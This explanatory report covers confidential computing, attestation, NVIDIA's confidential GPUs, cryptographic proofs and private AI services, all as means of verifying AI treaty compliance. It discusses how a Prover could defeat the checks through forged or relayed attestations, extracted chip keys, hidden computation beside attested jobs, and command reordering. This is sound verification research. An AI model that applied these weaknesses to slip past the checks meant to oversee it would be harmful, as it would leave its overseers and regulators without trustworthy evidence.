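# Confidential computing and cybersecurity for AI verification

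## What verifiers need and what confidential computing offers

Confidential computing runs a program so that not even the computer's owner can read or change what the program is working on. The processor closes off part of the memory from everything else on the machine, and it can sign a statement identifying the program it has started. Chip makers built the technology mainly for the cloud, where a bank or a ministry may want to rent servers without having to trust the company that runs them. Researchers in AI governance have since taken it up as a way to let a regulator, an auditor or a rival government check how somebody trains, tests and uses AI systems without seeing the models, data or code.

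Verification is hard because the evidence that would prove compliance is often information that the inspected party has good reason to keep secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* and trace it through older arms control. An inspector who examines the weapons on a military base also learns about the base. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus against him. One of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol is that inspectors would have had to collect information on civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets.

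Inspection carries an added risk for AI because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, are a file, and an inspector who could copy the file would have the product. How severe the tradeoff between verification and secrecy is depends on how much a check reveals beyond the answer to its question. Harack and colleagues point out that a check that revealed nothing else might involve no tradeoff at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief, describes how confidential computing could come close to this. A developer and an evaluator agree on a program that both can read, each supplies inputs that the other cannot see, and both learn only the result.

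### Four subgoals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party whose AI activity is being checked, such as a company or a state, and the Verifier is the party that checks it. The proposed scheme covers only large-scale activity, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The Prover first declares, confidentially, which large computing clusters it owns and what it used them for. The Verifier must then establish four things.

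- Subgoal 1A: the declared work happened as declared. A model really came out of the training run that the Prover describes, or a text really came from the model that the Prover names.
- Subgoal 1B: the declared work has the properties that the rules demand. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, for instance a deployment without a required approval, or training data that include prohibited biological sequences.
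- Subgoal 2A: the known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Subgoal 2B: there are no hidden data centres, and no big scattered collections of chips that would serve as well as one.

If all four hold, the Prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. If one of them is weak, a sensible cheat will go there, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole verification regime by the subgoal where a violation is least likely to come to light. (Small violations spread over several subgoals could also add up, which they suggest handling with a margin in the thresholds.)

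Confidential computing applies most directly to subgoals 1A and 1B, which involve claims about a specific piece of work. Subgoals 2A and 2B are claims that something did not happen, and Harack and colleagues stress that these carry a much heavier burden of proof. Completeness, meaning that declared workloads account for all the computing that took place, requires evidence about every chip in a building, not just about one program. For 2B, a chip in an undeclared data centre will not send the Verifier any reports unless its makers built it to stop working without permission.

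### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Hash functions and digital signatures, both ordinary cryptography, are used throughout this field. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. To make digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a given message and that the message hasn't changed since.

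A commitment lets a Prover fix data now so that a Verifier can check it later. The Prover hashes a private record and gives the Verifier the hash. Months later, the Prover can reveal the record, and the Verifier checks that its hash matches the original. In practice, the Prover first adds random characters to the record, because otherwise the Verifier could hash its own guesses and look for a match.

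When a Prover commits to many records, a Verifier can check them by inspecting a random sample. Suppose a Prover commits to 1,000 records and 50 of them are false. If the Verifier inspects 100 at random, the chance that it misses every false one is about 1 in 200, and the Prover has revealed only a tenth of its records. A hash of a model's weights can also serve as a fingerprint for recognising the model later, but changing a single weight changes the hash, even if the model behaves just as before.

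A Prover can commit to an invented record as easily as to a real one, so a commitment does not show that the data is true. A Verifier would like something outside the Prover's control to compute and sign the hash as the work happens, which is roughly what confidential computing hardware is for.

### Inside a trusted execution environment

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual machines) can read whatever those virtual machines hold in memory, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the machine whose memory neither the hypervisor nor the people who control it can read.

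Confidential computing starts by isolating a program's memory. *Elevating Security with Arm CCA*, by Garcia-Tobin and Knight, describes how the chip designer Arm does this. A table records which zone each page of memory belongs to, and the hardware enforces it at every access. If the hypervisor tries to access a protected page, it gets an error. The hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time the program receives, so an operator can deprive the program of resources or shut it down, but cannot read its protected memory.

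This isolation ends at the edge of the processor, but most of a computer's memory is on separate chips. The memory controller therefore encrypts data leaving the processor and decrypts it when it returns, using a key kept in protected registers. Someone who forces a restart and reads what remains in memory gets only ciphertext. Encryption does not hide which memory addresses the program accesses, however, and a device wired between the processor and memory can observe this traffic and also interfere with it.

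Next comes the measurement, a hash of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. The machine builds it up during startup. It hashes each component before running it, and folds the result into a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software that loads later can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value, so it cannot erase evidence that an earlier stage was tampered with.

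A verifier in another country can rely on the measurement only if the chip signs it. The signed report, called an attestation, contains the measurement and details of the hardware and firmware, and a remote party can check it. The manufacturer burns a different secret key into each chip and certifies that key. The chip's key then certifies an attestation key, which is held in the hardware and signs the reports. A chain of certificates therefore runs from each report to the manufacturer's root certificate. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that without this chain, a verifier would know only that some key had signed the hash.

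The root of trust is the component and key that every later check assumes to be trustworthy. The trusted computing base is broader and includes all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Designers try to keep it small. For example, the Arm firmware that manages protected memory has no memory allocator, because the untrusted hypervisor can decide how to allocate memory without seeing any secrets.

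Products differ in how much they put inside the protected area. Intel's older SGX protects a single application, which developers had to write specifically for it. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect an entire virtual computer, called a confidential virtual machine, so existing software runs mostly unchanged. But the protected area then includes a full operating system and any bugs it has. Large AI models also need graphics processors, and NVIDIA's recent ones have a confidential mode with its own certificate chain.

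### From nonce to key

In a hypothetical case, a regulator keeps a confidential list of dangerous genetic sequences and wants to know whether a developer's training data contain any of them. The developer will not share the data, and the regulator will not share the list because it could help someone cause harm. Some months earlier, the developer gave the regulator a cryptographic commitment to its training data.

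1. Both sides read the source code of a small scanning program, build it, and work out the measurement that a chip ought to produce when it loads the program. All the program can output is a count of matches and a hash of the data it scanned.
2. The developer starts the program in a confidential virtual machine on its own server. The hardware measures the software as it loads, and the program generates a fresh pair of keys inside the TEE.
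3. The regulator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip returns a signed report containing the measurement, the firmware version, the nonce and the program's new public key.
5. The regulator follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root and checks the signature. It looks for its own nonce, makes sure that the firmware is not a version with known holes, and compares the measurement with the approved one.
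6. Only if everything matches does the regulator release the key that decrypts its list, and it encrypts that key so that only the program inside the TEE can open it.
7. The program decrypts the list, scans the data, and sends back the count and the hash, signed with its new key. The regulator compares the hash with the old commitment to make sure that these are the same data.

The nonce prevents replay attacks. Without it, the developer could run the approved program once, keep the report, and present it again after loading a different program. Gloria Z warns that if a system loads secrets before anyone has accepted the report, the data sit for a time in an unchecked machine. In commercial use, a key management service makes the comparison automatically when a program starts, usually within milliseconds according to Garcia-Tobin and Knight, and refuses to release the key if anything doesn't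 match.

The developer is protected differently from the regulator. It owns the server, so it doesn't need a TEE to keep its training data private. It is reassured because it has read the program and knows how little can come out. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that any test program that can only return "pass" or "fail" gives a Verifier very little room to smuggle information out.

### What a valid report leaves open

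A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is trustworthy. Gloria Z gives the example of somebody who runs an AI agent in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms by attestation that the machine loaded exactly the right software. The agent sends each prompt to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the TEE, so Anthropic receives the data. The software is doing what its author wrote, and a user who wanted the data to stay inside the TEE would have to learn from the code that it does not.

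Checking code that the other side wrote is hard. The Verifier needs to know that the source code it read produced the binary that the chip measured, which requires a build process that anyone can repeat to get an identical file. Most software projects do not have one. A setting that changes the program's behaviour but is not included in the measurement also defeats the check, even if the hash function is secure. The measurement describes the machine only at launch, so it may not reveal an attacker who takes over the operating system later.

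A report also cannot establish that the hardware is trustworthy, because the report's value depends on that already being true. Anyone who extracts a chip's key or gets a false key certified can produce valid reports for any program, without using the chip.

Finally, other programs may have run alongside an attested one. The same hypervisor can start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, and neither machine can detect the other. Gloria Z estimates how much computation this could hide. In a data centre with 10,000 processors, each doing 10^15 operations per second, a hidden 1 per cent comes to 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it would take a little under four months to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

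### A dishonest host and a determined state

Engineers designed confidential computing for cloud customers who worry about an administrator with too many privileges, or perhaps a technician who might tamper with the hardware. The host wants to keep its customers, and it protects its machines with cameras and locked cages. The chip comes from another company, which has no interest in the customers' data.

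Most of those reassuring conditions are absent under a treaty. The Prover owns the machines and can study one in a laboratory for as long as it likes. It may also have intelligence services and legal authority over the chip maker. Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats unless it expects to be caught.

The main risk also differs from that in cloud computing, where customers mostly fear exposure of their data. A state that runs its own model on its own servers can already see its data, so the Verifier's main fear is a forged report, along with the loss of any secret tests it has sent in. Forgery also gains an attacker more than eavesdropping does, because one stolen attestation key can sign any number of false reports until somebody notices and the maker revokes it.

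The hardware's security record so far is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers on small budgets got around the security features of leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but usually not those in the silicon. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

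Opinions differ on how much of this will improve with time. Baker and colleagues think the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks confidential computing can already be used for some checks, but is probably not secure against everything a state can do. It reports that expert estimates for hardware verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

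Gloria Z is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can find and fix most of the problems, companies selling private AI services have a commercial reason to pay for the work, and open chip designs are slowly making hardware easier to inspect. Gloria Z still lists the chip maker's control of the keys among the problems with no settled solution. Treating this problem separately seems right, because years of patching will help against a state that has to find a flaw, but not against one that can order a manufacturer to certify a false key.

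### Doing without trusted hardware

Two families of methods rely on mathematics instead of trust in the chip maker. Neither can yet replace a TEE for large models, though one has improved a lot in the past year.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. It takes a lot of memory and computation. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), one ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers and can take up about 29 megabytes, while the same numbers unencrypted would need 64 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The largest model in those experiments was Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Adding processors does not always help. In a comparison in *TurboFHE* (2026), an earlier system ran slower on eight graphics cards than on four because the links between the cards were too slow. A more basic problem is that the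 method hides data from the operator but does not, by itself, show a Verifier that the operator ran the right computation.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a Verifier check a claim about a model's computation without trusting the chip maker. The Prover turns the model's arithmetic into a very large system of equations, commits to the intermediate values, and answers challenges at random points. A false step would break the equations at almost every point, so a modest number of checks is enough. The Verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, sees not having to trust the chip maker as the main reason to prefer proofs, since attestation only moves trust to the vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to leaks.

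In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation for 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that length. The old objection that proofs are too slow relies on outdated figures. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and as recently as June 2026 Gloria Z put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

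A fifty-fold overhead is still large for a data centre that is already full. A Prover that proved one in every hundred responses at that rate would need 41 to 50 per cent more computing. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide the weights, and Solberg describes its use on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, so size alone no longer rules the method out. But it works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token of output. Song puts its proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times what a standard serving system needs to read the same text.

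Another difficulty is that both systems prove an integer version of the model, while companies run models in floating-point arithmetic. A proof needs exact whole numbers, and floating-point results shift slightly with the hardware and the batch size. On one text collection, Sable's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the ordinary version 86.3 per cent of the time. A company could serve the integer version to its customers, and Solberg found only small losses in standard tests on two other models. If the company kept serving the ordinary version, its proofs would describe a similar model rather than the one its customers use. Song's own design instead checks random samples of the real floating-point computation. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass, and a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters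 took 450 seconds.

Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds to prove one 512-token challenge, not counting the commitment to the weights. Frontier training runs process trillions of tokens, so proofs like these would have to be spot checks.

Proofs that required less computation would not help achieve subgoal 2A either. As Song puts it, such a proof establishes possession of a valid record of a computation. It does not show which processor executed what. A Prover could supply a valid proof for every response it declared and still train an undeclared model in the next rack.

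## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects a model only while it stays in the memory of the main processor (CPU). Large models do nearly all their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and exchange data with the CPU over a connection called PCIe. Whoever runs the server can tap that connection. On an ordinary GPU, an administrator can also read the card's memory and change its settings directly.

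A virtual machine usually protects data that leave the CPU by encrypting them first. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works for a disk or a network card because the device only carries the data and never needs the key. It does not work for a GPU, which needs the data decrypted to compute on them. The GPU therefore has to become part of the protected area, and the virtual machine has to check it before sending it anything, because the operator could have plugged in a different device.

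NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, were the first commercial GPUs to support confidential computing. Their confidential mode works only with a CPU that also supports confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists Intel TDX or AMD SEV as a requirement, and recommends the SNP version of SEV because it also guards against tampering with memory.

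### From the fused key to the first calculation

NVIDIA publishes few details of the design. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed it by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU and comparing that traffic with the company's patents, so parts of their account are inferred.

Like the CPU makers, NVIDIA burns a certified device key into each chip, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read the key. When the GPU starts, code fixed in the silicon checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The GPU then derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware, and the device key certifies this attestation key. An operator can install different firmware, but the GPU will run it only if NVIDIA has signed it.

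Next, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU use a handshake to agree on a shared secret. From this they derive a separate key for each channel and direction, 44 in all on an H100. To send weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts them in its private memory and copies the ciphertext into a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the operator can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. Each channel also keeps a counter that is used to encrypt every message, so an operator who puts an old ciphertext back into the buffer only causes an error.

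A hardware firewall blocks direct access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues read an H100's entire register space in four-byte steps, first with the protection off and then with it on. With it on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what they are for.

Before anyone releases a secret to this machine, they need evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. The GPU's signed report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The checking software follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads signed lists of the expected values for that driver and firmware and compares the records against them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*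 describes how to combine this with the CPU's evidence. An agent in the virtual machine sends both reports to a key broker outside it. The broker uses a separate service to test them against approved values, and that service can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA's online checker. If everything matches, the broker sends the key that decrypts the model.

The GPU's report identifies the chip and its firmware but not the AI model, and it would be just as valid during a prohibited training run. The virtual machine loads the model and the code that uses it, so a Verifier who wants to know which weights produced an answer has to learn that from the program running there, whose measurement the CPU signs. Software in the virtual machine also checks the GPU, so the Verifier has to confirm that the approved software includes this step.

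The two reports must also come from the same machine. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both engineers at NVIDIA, list binding separate components together as an unsolved problem. The binding is meant to prevent relay and substitution attacks, in which a genuine report comes from a chip other than the one doing the work. Attackers with access to a server's memory bus have already forged GPU attestations. NVIDIA also certifies the key, signs the firmware, publishes the expected values and often runs the check, so a state that distrusts the company gains little by hosting its own key broker.

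### What is encrypted and what is only enclosed

Unlike a CPU with confidential computing, the GPU does not encrypt what it writes to its own memory, in Gu and colleagues' account. Weights and prompts lie in its protected region as plaintext, which lets it work at full speed. Firewalls keep other devices out, and the physical protection is the package, since the memory sits in the same sealed unit as the processor. (Descriptions differ on this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, include GPU memory among the places where data stay encrypted.)

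Reading that memory directly would require opening the package and probing tiny connections, with a high chance of ruining the chip. Gu and colleagues treat such attacks as outside the design's threat model, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels altogether. However, a state that owns thousands of the chips can ruin many of them while learning how to carry out the attack.

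Gu and colleagues also examined six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found that the contents of most messages were well protected, but the information around them was not always. On the main command channel, the driver encrypts each command but leaves the headers readable. An operator can see when calls happen and can alter the pointers that mark which command comes next, so commands might run out of order, run twice or not run at all. An operator can also infer the size of a large transfer from how long it takes. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing some memory is unprotected. The team could not determine whether the same is true of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that handles the weights, because its code is closed.

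They tested a single H100, reported all their findings to NVIDIA, and did not demonstrate stealing weights or changing a result. For verification, the possible reordering of commands seems more worrying than the leaks, because a Prover might use it to interfere with a computation that the Verifier believes is protected.

### From one GPU to a rack

The first software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which a model of 80 billion parameters fills at one byte per parameter. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so at that size per parameter they do not fit on one GPU.

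NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the much faster links that connect the GPUs to each other. Gu and colleagues give performance as the reason. Anyone able to tap the NVLink connections inside the server could therefore read what the GPUs exchange.

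The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, fixed that weakness by building encryption into the link hardware. One virtual machine can now use up to eight GPUs with encrypted links, and the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced in March that it was running this setup in production on B200s. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, though some sources still describe a one-GPU limit. For example, Gu and colleagues reported in a 2026 conference paper that their server could not combine GPUs. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them can hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

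NVIDIA requires every GPU in such a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. An auditor who needs one GPU therefore occupies all eight. But the Prover also cannot keep some GPUs free for an undeclared job, at least in the configurations NVIDIA supports.

Confidential computing for a whole rack is arriving more slowly than the announcements suggest. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with confidential computing throughout. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer it from the second half of the year. NVIDIA now describes the rack as in full production, but a compatibility list from the vendor Super Protocol (2026), dated 21 October, still listed it as "expected", along with the 72-GPU racks of the Blackwell generation.

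The same day, NVIDIA announced a different arrangement, called Confidential Bare Metal, for the existing Blackwell racks. According to Super Protocol, the customer has to build and harden the host operating system and all the software above it. This would make the trusted computing base much larger, and a Verifier would have to read far more code before it could learn anything from a measurement.

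### The cost in speed

In July 2026 NVIDIA published its own benchmarks in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 GPUs under Intel TDX, with 4 to 256 requests at a time. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, used a server with eight B200s and ran each job twice, with confidential mode on and off, changing nothing else.

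| Measured by | Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | 2.0 to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA | The same model, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0 to 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), eight GPUs, 2,048 tokens out | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, eight GPUs, 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
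| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, modified software, 256 tokens out | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs | 13% |

(For training, the slowdown is the extra time per step. For the other jobs it is the loss in tokens per second.)

NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of unprotected performance is a favourable case, and its worst result was 92.5%. The table in its post also omits how long a user waits for the first token. Still, the two sets of results agree fairly well for large models on well-configured software.

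The bad results have two causes. First, every command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In one test, a common serving program issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single unit. Second, standard software may make the GPU wait while each new token travels back through the staging buffer. Moving that transfer to a separate worker removes the wait. NVIDIA's benchmark used software with changes like these, but Asad and Grunseid found that they were not yet standard in the programs most people install.

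The other cause is encryption between GPUs, which takes 10 to 18 per cent of the links' bandwidth. Software cannot recover this bandwidth. The loss mainly slows the stage when the model reads the prompt, so the slowdown is greatest for short answers. Training uses the links constantly. The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed.

Studies of the older chips are consistent with this. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput, though the larger of the two models it tested reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with protection than without. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on an H200 shrank as batches and prompts grew.

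These overheads are all much smaller than those of Solberg's cryptographic proofs. A developer could hardly object to the overhead of confidential mode for inference. For training, a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent would add 9 to 12 days to a three-month run, which a company racing its competitors would notice.

Confidential mode switches off the GPU's profiling tools and fine-grained timers, because they could leak secrets. A Verifier therefore can't use readings from them to recognise from outside what kind of work the GPU is doing.

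### Protecting weights on somebody else's machine

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes how a company could run its model on hardware whose owner must not see the weights. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so all parties can read its source code. A key service releases the decryption key to the loader after attestation. The paper compares two ways of adding an accelerator (a GPU or another chip specialised for AI) to this design.

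An accelerator can have its own isolation, decryption and attestation. The strongest version of this design keeps the decryption key inside the accelerator, so the CPU only passes along ciphertext it cannot read and needs no TEE. In the other version, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's design, as Gu and colleagues describe it, is of this second kind, because the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before passing them on. The weights are then only as safe as the weaker of the two chips, and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's protections.

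The second approach connects an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the CPU. Either the hardware lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE. The weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and the paper describes the approach as "not airtight". It could stop a rogue administrator who has only software access, but not someone who can attach a probe to the circuit board. An accelerator without attestation also gives a remote Verifier no signed evidence of what it is. A company might accept these weaknesses in its own building, but the protection would be inadequate for a developer asked to place its model in a data centre that a rival government can enter.

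Even with native support, the weights may leak through the key service. If that service runs in the cloud, a thief with an administrator's account can change its rules so that it releases the key to any program. For models that need protection from capable states, the paper follows a RAND report in recommending that the key be created inside the TEE and never leave it. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine has to load the weights. The weights can also leak if engineers retire a loader because of a security hole but the key service still accepts its measurement. An attacker can then run the old version and use the hole to steal the weights.

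The paper excludes the links between accelerators from its scope. This is a large omission for a model spread over eight GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results. Hopper GPUs send those results unencrypted, even though each chip natively supports confidential computing.

### Locating chips and connecting thousands of them

NVIDIA has also started using attestation to keep track of chips. Its *Confidential Compute* news page lists Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for operators of large numbers of GPUs, under May 2026, and Nertney and Gilson describe it as an extension of the attestation methods from confidential computing. A signed report shows which chip answered, but not where the chip is. A Verifier could estimate the chip's maximum distance by timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within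 a two-millisecond round trip is at most about 200 kilometres away. The time the GPU takes to sign its reply makes this estimate less precise, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from anywhere.

Frontier training needs far more GPUs than any of these protected groups contain. IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that Google's clusters of Rubin GPUs will scale to 80,000 GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several. A site with 80,000 GPUs would have 10,000 separate groups if each group held eight GPUs, or more than 1,100 if each group were a rack of 72.

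The connections between those groups are the main technical obstacle. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly and sends the data to another server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go through the staging buffer to the CPU, across the network to another CPU, and through a second buffer to the other GPU. The buffers carry about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, while the encrypted links among four B200s carried 156 in a typical training operation. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, so their figure of 10 to 13 per cent applies only within a single server.

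A newer standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards access a virtual machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid expect it to make staging buffers unnecessary, but their server did not yet support it. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's drivers for Hopper and Blackwell still relied on these buffers, and that Linux first supported encrypting the PCIe link only in February 2026.

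A Verifier would also have to check thousands of reports and establish that the machines that produced them were all working on the declared run. Nertney and Gilson said in June that NVIDIA had a solution for confidential computing across several machines with Vera Rubin. They also said that attesting the dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches in such systems was a challenge.

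## Private AI services from Apple and WhatsApp

Apple and Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, run AI services in which a customer's phone checks an attestation before it sends any data. The customers did not write the software on the servers and cannot enter the data centers. A Verifier would be in a similar position, so these services are a large-scale trial of using signed measurements to convince outsiders.

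Apple and WhatsApp built private AI services because phones cannot run the largest language models. Some requests have to go to a data centre, where a server must decrypt them to answer them. Outsiders normally can't check what happens to the data after that. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's service in June 2024, gives the example of a software update that starts logging sensitive data in a way researchers cannot detect.

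### How a phone checks a server

Apple's original servers use the company's own chips, with the same secure startup and key storage as an iPhone. A request goes through these steps.

1. The phone contacts Apple through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. It presents a single-use credential that shows it may use the service but does not identify the user.
2. Apple's load balancer, which shares work out among servers, returns a short list of servers that are probably free.
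3. The phone checks the certificate and attestation of each one. It accepts a server only if the measurement matches a software release in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers cannot look at requests even while they are fixing a breakdown.

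Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar service that summarises unread messages and suggests wording for new ones. It runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100s. For each connection, the virtual machine obtains a fresh attestation report covering a new public key and the phone's nonce (a new random number). It sends this report inside the usual server certificate at the start of the encrypted connection. WhatsApp's app contains AMD's root key and a list of minimum firmware versions, so the phone can check the report without asking Meta for the correct values.

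One feature sends data out of the protected area by design. If a question needs recent information, the model can write a search query of up to 100 characters, which the program sends unencrypted to Meta and on to a search engine. Users can see these queries and switch the feature off.

### Transparency logs

The phone needs a trustworthy list of acceptable measurements. If the operator supplied the list, it could give one user a list that included a spying version of the software. A transparency log prevents this because it is public and append-only, meaning the operator can add entries but not remove them. The phone rejects any release that is missing from the log. The operator could still run a spying version, but it would have to publish the hash where everybody could see it, which would leave lasting evidence.

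A common way to make a log append-only is a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole list. Altering an old entry changes that final hash. Apple promises that nobody can remove a release from its log without detection. Meta's log is simpler, and Meta acknowledges that it is not a Merkle tree. The internet company Cloudflare maintains it and signs each entry with a timestamp and a number that always increases. Outsiders therefore rely on Cloudflare not to alter the list or show different versions to different people. This is a reasonable safeguard against Meta, though a rival state might worry that the US government could pressure both companies.

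Apple's log holds measurements of all the code that runs on its servers. Meta's log has separate entries for operating systems, applications, models, the instructions given to models (system prompts) and the identities of authorised machines. Its entries expire, after a few weeks for an operating system and a few months for a model. Every three hours Meta publishes a list of withdrawn releases, and phones reject anything on it. This helps with a weakness in the confidential inference designs described earlier, which could let an attacker go back to an old loader with a known security hole.

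Researchers can examine much of the software that the hashes identify. Apple promises to publish every release's binaries within 90 days of its log entry. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the source code released for some important components and a virtual server that anyone with a suitable Mac can run, modify and debug. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on the servers, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. Meta releases its binaries to "eligible researchers". WhatsApp users can also export a record of their own requests, including the attestation reports.

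A phone may therefore send data to a new software release for up to three months before outsiders can inspect the software. Later inspection may be enough to deter a company that fears a scandal, but a Verifier would probably want to inspect the software before it runs.

Meta does not release its model weights or system prompts, and its log contains only their hashes. This has little effect on privacy, because Meta loads the weights in a format that cannot carry executable code. It would be a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to know which model a company is serving. The regulator could see that the model had not changed since last week, but could tell whether that model had passed a required safety test only if the testers had recorded the same hash.

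### Linking a hash to source code

A measurement identifies a compiled binary, but inspectors want to read its source code. An operator could show them harmless source code and run a binary compiled from different code. Inspectors can rule this out by compiling the source code themselves and checking that the resulting binary has the same hash.

Two builds of ordinary software from the same source code usually have different hashes. Compilers often record the time or the folder names in the finished file, and build scripts may download whichever version of a library is newest. Any such difference changes the hash, so an inspector cannot tell whether a mismatch is harmless or comes from a hidden backdoor. A reproducible build removes these variations. The developers specify the exact version of every compiler, library and script, usually by its hash, and strip out details such as dates, so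 anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file.

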